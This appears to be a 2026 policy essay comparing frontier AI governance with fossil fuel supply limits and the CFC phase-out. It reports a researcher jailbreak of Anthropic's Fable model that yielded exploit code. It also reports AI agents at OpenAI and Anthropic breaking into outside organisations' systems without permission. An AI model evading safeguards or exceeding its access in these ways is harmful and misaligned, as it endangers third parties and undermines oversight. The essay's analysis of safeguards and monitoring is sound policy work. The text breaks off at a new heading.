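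The Santa Marta conference did not negotiate limits on production. The hosts promised a summary and a full report, which they launched in London that summer. The Government of the Netherlands' *Transitioning away from fossil fuels conference concludes with 5 key deliverables* (2026) describes the results as a practical platform for working together. According to Carbon Brief, a climate news site, Tuvalu and Ireland will host a second conference in 2027. So far, Santa Marta has given willing countries a place to plan, but it has not brought in the producers whose consent the UN talks lacked.

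The Production Gap Report (2025) found that governments together plan to produce 120% more fossil fuel in 2030 than is consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and 77% more than is consistent with 2°C. In 2023, the gap for 1.5°C was 110%.

Refusing new fossil fuel projects would no longer be enough to keep warming within 1.5°C. Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) estimates that existing mines and wells would emit nearly seven times the remaining carbon budget for that limit. Oil Change International campaigns against fossil fuels, and the ratio is high partly because little of the budget is left. Even so, the estimate implies that governments would have to close working mines and wells early, which is much harder than refusing permission for new ones.

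### Why having few producers has not been enough

Producers have strong reasons to resist limits, and their customers often side with them. People need fuel to get to work and heat their homes, and cars, boilers and power stations take time to replace. Cutting supply faster than people can switch raises prices, and governments fear higher prices more than criticism from campaigners.

The Iran conflict in 2026 gave a rough idea of how slowly people change their oil use. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Yet the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, expects emissions from oil to fall by only 1.9% over the year, probably as a short-term response to the energy shock (*Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, 2026). Pipelines and stocks can replace some of the missing oil, so this figure doesn't cleanly measure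 how demand responded. Emissions from electricity generation fell in the first half of the year, according to Climate TRACE (2026), although some people had feared that countries short of oil and gas would burn more coal.

The comparison with AI depends on which layer of the supply chain governments control. In the leakage formula, s measures how easily other suppliers can replace a missing one. It is large enough for oil to undo much of a single producer's cut, but it would be close to zero for years for EUV machines, because only ASML can make them. ASML's position is therefore much stronger than that of Saudi Aramco, which accounts for less than 5% of fossil emissions.

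AI developers resemble oil companies. If one developer stopped training new models, its customers could soon switch to a rival with better ones. Developers also depend on their product as much as oil companies do, so their small number does not make them more willing to stop.

A better reason to expect AI to be easier to govern is that people could keep using existing models under a cap on new training runs, whereas a cap on oil would restrict the supply of a fuel they already use.

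### Neglected or defeated?

Supporters of supply-side policy would deny that it has failed, because governments have hardly tried it. The Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels, and for decades climate policy concentrated on what people burned while many governments subsidised production. If so, slow progress on climate change is weak evidence about what control over a few producers could achieve, much as four years of leaky export controls on chips are weak evidence about what a strict ban could achieve.

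Neglect is only part of the explanation, since producing states blocked the proposed roadmap at COP30. They may have succeeded partly because the roadmap called for them to give up income and offered them nothing in return. The treaty that Asheim and colleagues propose would raise the price producers receive, and Harstad's plan would pay them directly, so opposition to the roadmap does not show that producers would reject those terms.

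Cheaper substitutes could also weaken the opposition. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two thirds of the growth in energy demand in 2026, but that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting fall in emissions. In 2025, coal-fired power generation fell in China and India in the same year for the first time since the 1970s. As customers need less coal and oil, governments can limit production without raising prices as much.

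Large producers have also cooperated before, though for profit. Members of the oil cartel OPEC have repeatedly agreed to cut output to raise prices, but have often pumped more than their quotas. A climate treaty would need deeper cuts lasting decades, and no group of major producers has yet attempted one.

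## CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol as a precedent

Oil producers have not accepted deep cuts, but the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), another concentrated industry, have. CFCs are synthetic gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and used to clean electronics. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, because the reaction does not use it up. The ozone layer protects people, crops and wildlife from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

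In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission agreed to limit CFCs, and later revisions ended nearly all production. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) puts the fall in production of ozone-depleting chemicals at 99%. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

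People who want limits on AI cite the Montreal Protocol as proof that governments can control a concentrated industry. Others doubt the comparison is fair. In an EA Forum thread started by Dlal, one commenter calls ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because a few plants made the chemicals and substitutes were easy to adopt. A reply says that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of frontier laboratories in one country. That is true of developers within six months of the frontier, but not of those within a year.

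### A small industry with little at stake

By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major producers. As with AI developers, the number depends on which companies are counted. Nineteen companies joined a research programme that followed a DuPont workshop in 1972, and 13 producers began to test substitutes together after the Montreal Protocol.

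CFCs were a small part of their producers' business. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, they brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987. For Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, they made up 0.5% of annual sales, or roughly 200 million of about 40 billion marks. Margins were also thin. American demand for aerosols had collapsed in the 1970s and left producers with spare capacity, so prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

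### From opposition to support

DuPont at first resisted limits on CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, and helped pay for the research. It also urged Congress to wait two or three years, and a spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. Andersen and colleagues report that one trade magazine even suggested Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents.

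Customers began to abandon CFCs before Congress acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978, while European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols. By one estimate, US producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban.

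The pressure on CFC producers eased in the early 1980s, when the US National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes after spending about $70 million on it.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared every spring. A year later two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. In March 1988 a panel of scientists found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

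### Profit, science and pressure

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change mainly to profit. Substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large companies had the engineering skill to make them. But customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It planned to meet up to 40% of the old demand with HCFCs, relatives of CFCs that do much less damage to ozone. At five times the price, 40% of the old volume would bring in twice the old revenue.

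The plan worked less well than DuPont hoped. AT&T and other electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs, or to avoid cleaning them at all. World use of CFC-113, the main cleaning solvent, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. According to Andersen and colleagues, only 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to fluorine-based substitutes such as those DuPont sold. If 15% of uses meant 15% of the volume, sales at five times the price would have brought in only three quarters of the old revenue. This doesn't refute the profit explanation, because DuPont based its decision on what it expected in 1986.

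Falkner argues that companies played a large role but did not control the outcome. Governments relied on producers to tell them which substitutes were feasible, which gave producers influence over the timetable. American producers, for example, helped secure a long phase-out period for HCFCs. But producers and their customers often wanted different things, and each split made it easier for governments to tighten the rules. Customers were sometimes more reluctant than producers to give up CFCs. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because 140 million American cars still had air conditioners that used them.

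DuPont's executives said they had followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but by then the company had been preparing for substitutes for two years. When it first changed its position in 1986, scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole, although DuPont's own calculations had given it reason to worry.

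The threat of domestic rules also mattered. DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the industry's main lobby group both believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would be milder and would also bind DuPont's European rivals. The profit explanation depends on this threat too, because substitutes had no market without regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that the treaty needed public pressure, scientific knowledge and commercial incentives together.

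None of this explains why governments with no company like DuPont joined. According to Jehn (2026), Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the opponents because they were major producers. The economist Scott Barrett, who argues that treaties need credible punishments, stresses the treaty's limits on trade with non-members. Without them, CFC factories could have moved to countries that stayed out. Members gained by preventing this, so they had good reason to enforce the limits. As more countries joined, non-members lost more of their suppliers and customers, until joining was cheaper than staying out.

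### What the treaty required

The treaty had four main parts:

- **Phased cuts.** Rich countries first agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996.
- **Trade limits.** Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators.
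- **Help for poorer countries.** Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their extra costs, and by 2019 rich countries had given it about $4 billion.
- **Regular review.** Expert panels reported on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Members could then tighten an existing schedule without negotiating a new treaty.

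The blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) gives the fund the most credit. China and India, which had doubted the original treaty, joined soon after members created the fund, but the trade limits were taking effect at about the same time. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science and diplomacy foundation GESDA, the political scientist Frank Biermann says it is still unclear whether the money or the trade limits mattered more.

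Members also began limiting CFCs before substitutes were ready. Chemists had identified promising compounds by the early 1980s, but DuPont did not expect to sell the main new refrigerant until the end of 1990. The first cuts were modest enough for governments to accept while companies were still developing alternatives.

### Smuggling and the return of CFC-11

The treaty created a black market in the 1990s. American drivers still needed CFCs to refill their car air conditioners, but a tax and then the end of production pushed up the price. Smugglers brought in CFCs from Russia, which kept making them until about 2000, and from developing countries that could still make them legally. Some labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the rules allowed imports of recycled ones. By rough estimates, the illegal trade was 20,000 tonnes a year or more worldwide, about 2% of the roughly one million tonnes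 companies made each year in the late 1980s. The trade shrank as customs officers learned to spot it and people scrapped old equipment.

A more surprising violation came after 2010, when nearly all CFC production should have ended. The air held roughly five million tonnes of CFC-11, a gas once common in foam. Sunlight destroys about 100,000 tonnes of it each year, and old foam and refrigerators were leaking about 50,000 tonnes, so the total should have fallen by about 50,000 tonnes a year. After 2012 it fell much more slowly. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and inferred that someone was making the gas again.

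CFC-11 was accumulating faster in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, so the source was in the north. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan then helped scientists trace about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners found Chinese foam makers who admitted that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, back to roughly their level before the rise.

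Scientists took about six years to discover this violation, and stopping most of it took about a year. They could find it because CFCs stay in the air for decades and anyone with the right instruments can measure them. Researchers trying to count smuggled AI chips have no comparable way to detect them, which is one reason their estimates vary so widely.

A six-year delay was also tolerable for ozone because the damage depends on the total amount of gas, so a few years of extra emissions slightly slow the ozone layer's recovery. But if a single forbidden AI training run could produce a catastrophe, inspectors would have to find it before it finished.

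### What AI companies would have to give up

For a company that sells only AI, frontier models are the whole business. Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It has also committed about $900 billion to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030 (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026)). That total is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position because they have large businesses besides frontier models.

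A cap on training would not take away all this revenue. Companies could still sell their existing models, and if the cap covered everyone, no rival could release a better one. They could also spend less on research. *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Even a moderate cut in spending could have made it profitable. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting change in the value of bonds that convert into shares. Leading AI companies could therefore gain from a cap, as DuPont expected to gain from the CFC treaty.

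But in the autumn of 2026 investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. They were paying for growth, much of which depends on better models. A cap would also protect the leaders only for a while, since cheaper training and open weights would let other developers catch up with the leaders' models.

Lobbying by AI companies has also grown. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, links the increase to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. In federal filings for July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for each. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes POGO's higher total of $7.5 million to differences in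 how the companies count their spending. Meta spent more than any of them, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

These sums are small for companies of this size. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives Anthropic's spending for the first half of the year as $3.53 million, which brings its nine-month total to about $5.6 million, or less than two cents for every $100 of revenue. The filings leave out campaign donations and advertising, so they understate the industry's political spending.

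The filings also list the subjects a company raised, but not which side it took. They therefore cannot, on their own, support the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation, as reported by Infobae. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, and OpenAI on oversight of AI safety and on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). OpenAI also sought protection from antitrust law so that competitors could share information. CFC producers cooperated similarly when they pooled their toxicity tests of substitutes.

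### How closely the two cases match

| Condition | CFCs, late 1980s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Fewer than half a dozen major ones | At least nine developers within a year of the frontier, but one maker of EUV machines |
| Substitutes | Known but not yet on sale, at five to ten times the price | Existing models for many uses; none for the most capable systems |
| Share of revenue | 2% at DuPont, 0.5% at Hoechst | Nearly all at Anthropic and OpenAI, much less at Google and Meta |
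| Military value | Useful for cleaning electronics and putting out fires, but replaceable | High, and a lead over rivals is part of the value |
| Agreed science | Cause of the ozone hole uncertain when countries signed, clear within a year | No agreement on how dangerous future models will be, or when |
| Ease of detection | Air samples reveal hidden production, sometimes after years | Large clusters are visible; small ones and smuggled chips are hard to find |

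The chip supply chain is the best reason to think AI is easier to govern. ASML makes every EUV machine, whereas DuPont had only about a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, and chemical companies in India, China and Mexico were expanding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while controlled nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each. A country that refused to join an AI agreement would have much more trouble making its own chips than a country outside the ozone treaty would have had making its own CFCs.

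DuPont's history also shows that a company can come to accept limits. It fought regulation for more than a decade, then changed its position within months, once it expected rules anyway and saw that it could profit from them because it was better placed than its rivals to sell the substitutes. Similarly, an AI company that thinks it is good at safety might want costly safety rules that its competitors would struggle to meet.

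The comparison is weakest on substitutes. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and other chemicals could provide both without harming ozone. In the GESDA article, the political scientist Matthew Paterson notes that nobody worried about having to use a different hairspray. If AI is dangerous because it could help someone make a weapon, a model that refuses such requests might serve most customers just as well. But if the danger comes from very high general ability, customers are paying for the very quality that makes the model dangerous, and a safer substitute would have to be less capable.

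Militaries may have more reason to keep AI than they had to keep CFCs. The American armed forces once required contractors to clean electronics with CFC solvents, but dropped the requirement when other methods worked. No country gained an advantage by keeping CFCs, whereas a military that gave up more capable AI might fall behind a rival that kept it. Companies are already selling AI for military use. Dozens of AI-focused defence start-ups spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026).

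AI companies also acknowledge the danger more openly than CFC producers did at first. The first risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways. DuPont changed course after its own scientists confirmed a threat, but Anthropic is still building more capable models. This is a reason to doubt that better evidence alone would change what companies do.

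The discovery of the ozone hole helped countries agree to limit CFCs. In March 1985, two months before the hole was reported, 34 countries had agreed the Vienna Convention, which required no cuts but gave them a way to work together. They signed limits thirty months later. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, thinks the economics and politics of AI make international coordination close to impossible at present, and advises governments to prepare for a crisis that might change this. Similar preparation worked for ozone partly because the hole was alarming but not yet disastrous, and an AI crisis might not leave as much time.

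The treaty's trade limits may be the easiest part to copy. Scharre's proposal to sell advanced chips only to countries that regulate them would work similarly, and outsiders would have fewer alternatives than they had with CFCs. But trade limits push a country to join only if joining would lift them. The United States now withholds its best chips from China without offering them in return for restraint, so the Chinese government has little reason to sign.

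## Misuse, racing and misalignment under concentrated control

An agreement like the Montreal Protocol would help with some dangers from AI more than others. Misuse is harm people do with a model, racing is cutting safety to keep up with rivals, and misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. For each danger, how much it helps to have few actors depends on who has to comply, what can make them comply, and how long the protection lasts.

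### Misuse: refusing requests and refusing customers

The developer of a closed model can refuse a type of request from every user at once. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026 and judged to be its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version on general release refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

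A government can also act through the company. The United States did so in June 2026 with two models from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use and Mythos has fewer, for a small group of partners who use it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released both models.
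- **12 June:** The government barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States.
- **26 June:** It let a set of American organisations use Mythos again.
- **30 June:** It lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, took effect immediately, and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

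The government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order*, which cites Axios. A report by Amazon researchers then alarmed officials. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

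Anthropic disputes how much this mattered. It says the order came without specifics and that the flaws were minor. Fable had written attack code for only one of them, and Anthropic says every other model it tested could do the same. It names eight, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the government cut off everyone's access to a model to prevent something people could already do with a free one.

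Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but other researchers can repeat a test on models that are publicly available. The government's reversal does not settle the matter, because Anthropic changed the product first. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the US government's testers at CAISI agreed the safeguards were extremely strong.

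### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who slightly evades them will usually get only harmless help. It calls this a safety margin and made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers it instead. The new classifier blocks even more ordinary programming work.

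Anthropic distinguishes tricks that unlock one behaviour from a "universal" trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. Nobody had found a universal trick for Fable by the end of June, but Anthropic expects that people eventually will, and says that perfect resistance is probably impossible. A government that required perfect resistance would therefore probably block every release, and the industry has no agreed scale for judging imperfect safeguards. Anthropic and several partners have begun to draft one that would score a trick by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it.

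The government also cleared the two models in an unexpected order, with Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, coming back four days before Fable. Fortune (2026) took Fable's delay as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology widely available, even with Anthropic's limits. Officials could choose who got Mythos, whereas with Fable they had to trust the classifiers. Choosing customers is safer if the list is short and the government chooses well, but it leaves out most of the people who need to defend their computers.

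### A lever without a law

OpenAI faced the same problem that month when, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called thorough safety testing reasonable but said he did not like "the government picking the customers" (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, concluded from the episode that there was no consistent framework for regulating AI.

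Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. In June it accepted a looser arrangement. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the company agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on how it releases future ones, and report malicious activity.

Leicht thinks companies comply with such requests because they fear something worse, and never find out whether the government would have carried out its threat. He expects officials to gain more control through delay than through outright bans. A 2026 executive order has the National Security Agency decide which models matter to national security and gives the government about four weeks with a model before its release. An official who dislikes a model can delay its release by taking longer to test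 it.

All of this is possible because there are few companies. The government needed only one letter to one company to get what it wanted within hours. No control in biology works as fast, because no single supplier of DNA serves most of the people who might misuse it. But the letter applied only to Anthropic, so people who wanted help with the same flaws could turn to its competitors.

### Until the weights are public

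The protection ends when someone publishes a comparable model, and open models have recently trailed closed ones by three to seven months. Leicht observes that the government accepted Fable because of its classifiers, which cannot protect an open model. He expects officials to turn next to the companies that host open models, by tightening the rules on what agencies buy and quietly pressing cloud providers. That might make a dangerous open model harder to use commercially, but it would do little to stop a criminal who has a copy and rents a few chips.

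Mistakes in governing hosted models are also easier to reverse than mistakes in governing weights. The government reversed its order on Fable in 18 days, and the damage was mostly to customers' work and Anthropic's business. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the government could not have reversed the publication. This is a good reason to ask for much stronger evidence of safety before a company publishes weights than before it sells access. But the companies most likely to publish weights near the frontier are Chinese, and an American order does not bind them.

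Against misuse, then, control over a few companies mostly buys time, the adaptation buffer that Toner wants defenders to use.

### Racing: the companies that could slow down

Racing is a problem among the leading developers, so almost by definition only a few must cooperate to slow it. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the only developers within six months of the frontier in mid-2026, might slow the race for about six months before Chinese companies caught up. A longer slowdown would require an agreement covering at least nine developers and two governments.

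Companies' willingness to stop has weakened in one respect. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to how the leader behaves in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic could reply that a pause by one company would let a less careful one take the lead. If every company reasons that way, none will stop unless the others do.

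Yet companies did stop some work later that year, after their own systems had caused trouble:

- In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
- Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
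- In September OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The press reported that it had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

A short lead leaves a company little time to pause. Even a long lead at the frontier now lasts only about three months, so two weeks without any progress would use up about a seventh of it. OpenAI lost less time than that in its August pause because other work continued. Still, the companies accepted some delay without any promise from their rivals, which is better evidence of restraint than a pledge would be.

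These pauses are weaker evidence that the companies could coordinate. Each company stopped because of its own incidents and decided for itself when to start again. A company that has just lost control of an experiment has reasons to stop that are unrelated to racing, such as lawsuits and angry customers. The harder test is whether a company with no recent accident would slow down because a competitor had agreed to do the same.

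### Proposals to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

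The companies promised only to accept evaluators, which a company can do without losing ground to competitors. Coordinating on pace would be a much larger sacrifice. It may also be illegal, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back products. The government could remove that obstacle, or it could make an agreement unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every company.

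On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The signatories include all five American developers that were within a year of the frontier that summer, which shows how few people need to agree. But the accord has no legal force, and a company could meet all three requirements while training larger models as fast as before.

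Trump had already said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China, that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he said the technology had "some bad elements" to manage, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Only a few companies need to comply with regulation, but the government best placed to regulate them does not want to slow them down.

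### What the United States and China have agreed

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would limit how fast either country develops AI.

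Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He also said that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks included the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

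A promise about military decisions is easier to make than one about training because neither side gives up any capability. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping the promise, since a human who approves whatever the machine recommends looks the same from outside as one who thinks about it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. The agreement may still prevent some accidents, but it does not slow the race.

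Trump went further on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a significant change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China, but found no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement need not contradict the speech of the day before, since Trump may dislike rules written by many governments and still accept a bargain between two. If so, it matters a great deal that two countries hold most of the world's AI compute, because a bargain about emissions could never be limited to two countries.

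China's position is also more open to cooperation than the dispute over chips suggests. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Three days before Xi met Trump, however, the United States had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

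Barnett thinks lasting restraint of almost any kind needs international verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. He adds that slowing AI development would take largely the same monitoring as halting it. Even governments that wanted only a modest slowdown would therefore have to let inspectors into data centres and trust them. The September and November announcements include nothing of that sort. An incident channel might be a start, since officials who have warned each other about accidents may find it easier to discuss inspections.

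### Misalignment: inspectors without a test

Misaligned AI can do harm before a company releases it. In several incidents disclosed in 2026, AI agents being tested or trained at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Both are among the industry's most safety-minded companies and are obvious candidates for supervision.

Leicht calls this pattern temporary. The worst incidents come from careful laboratories because only they have such capable models so far, and he expects less careful developers to do more damage when they catch up. His argument is a good reason not to conclude that careful companies are the problem. It also means that having few developers does not protect against the mistakes those developers make.

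Measures that work against misuse mostly come too late here. The June order on Fable cut off customers, including those with no interest in attacking anyone, but because it targeted foreign nationals, Anthropic's American staff could still work with the model. If a system is dangerous in the laboratory, keeping it from the public may even make matters worse, because outsiders have less chance to notice its faults while the company keeps using it.

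Supervision has to reach inside the company instead, and the small number of developers helps. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, investigated what went wrong. The shortage of experts that Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasise is less of a problem when there are few companies to examine. Evaluators based permanently inside OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle spot a problem earlier.

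Leicht wants outside evaluators to grow quickly, partly to stop intelligence agencies from taking over the job. He suspects that a security agency would put deployment ahead of safety when politicians wanted results, and that secrecy would keep outsiders from correcting it. He also favours an investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which studies plane crashes and can demand evidence but does not write the rules. Such a body would learn from accidents, which helps as long as they are not catastrophic.

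Inspectors also need standards to check against. At a high-containment laboratory they can check the air pressure, filters and waste treatment, because engineers know how to contain a virus. Nobody has an equivalent checklist for a very capable AI system. Evaluators can check whether a company followed its own security rules and can test for bad behaviour, but good behaviour in a test does not establish that a more capable model will behave well outside the test.

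Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers each have a 30% chance in a given year of building a dangerously misaligned system without realising it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Removing one developer lowers this to 51%, while keeping all three but catching half of the dangerous systems in time lowers it to 39%. In this example, even a test that misses half of the dangerous systems reduces the risk more than removing a developer does. The calculation also assumes that a company stops when inspectors find a problem, which it may not do if it is racing its competitors.

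Without a reliable test, the only sure way to prevent a dangerous system is not to build it. Barnett expects disagreement even about that. He argues that companies will be most tempted to build models that automate AI research, because the danger from these is less obvious than from models that can attack directly. Some people inside the companies are worried anyway. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, and asked researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

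Supporters of a halt would say that having few developers makes stopping possible, and that researchers could use the time to find an alignment method. They are right that a halt is possible, but it would last only as long as the developers and their governments were willing to maintain it, and each would depend on the others to hold back.

### Where the argument fits best

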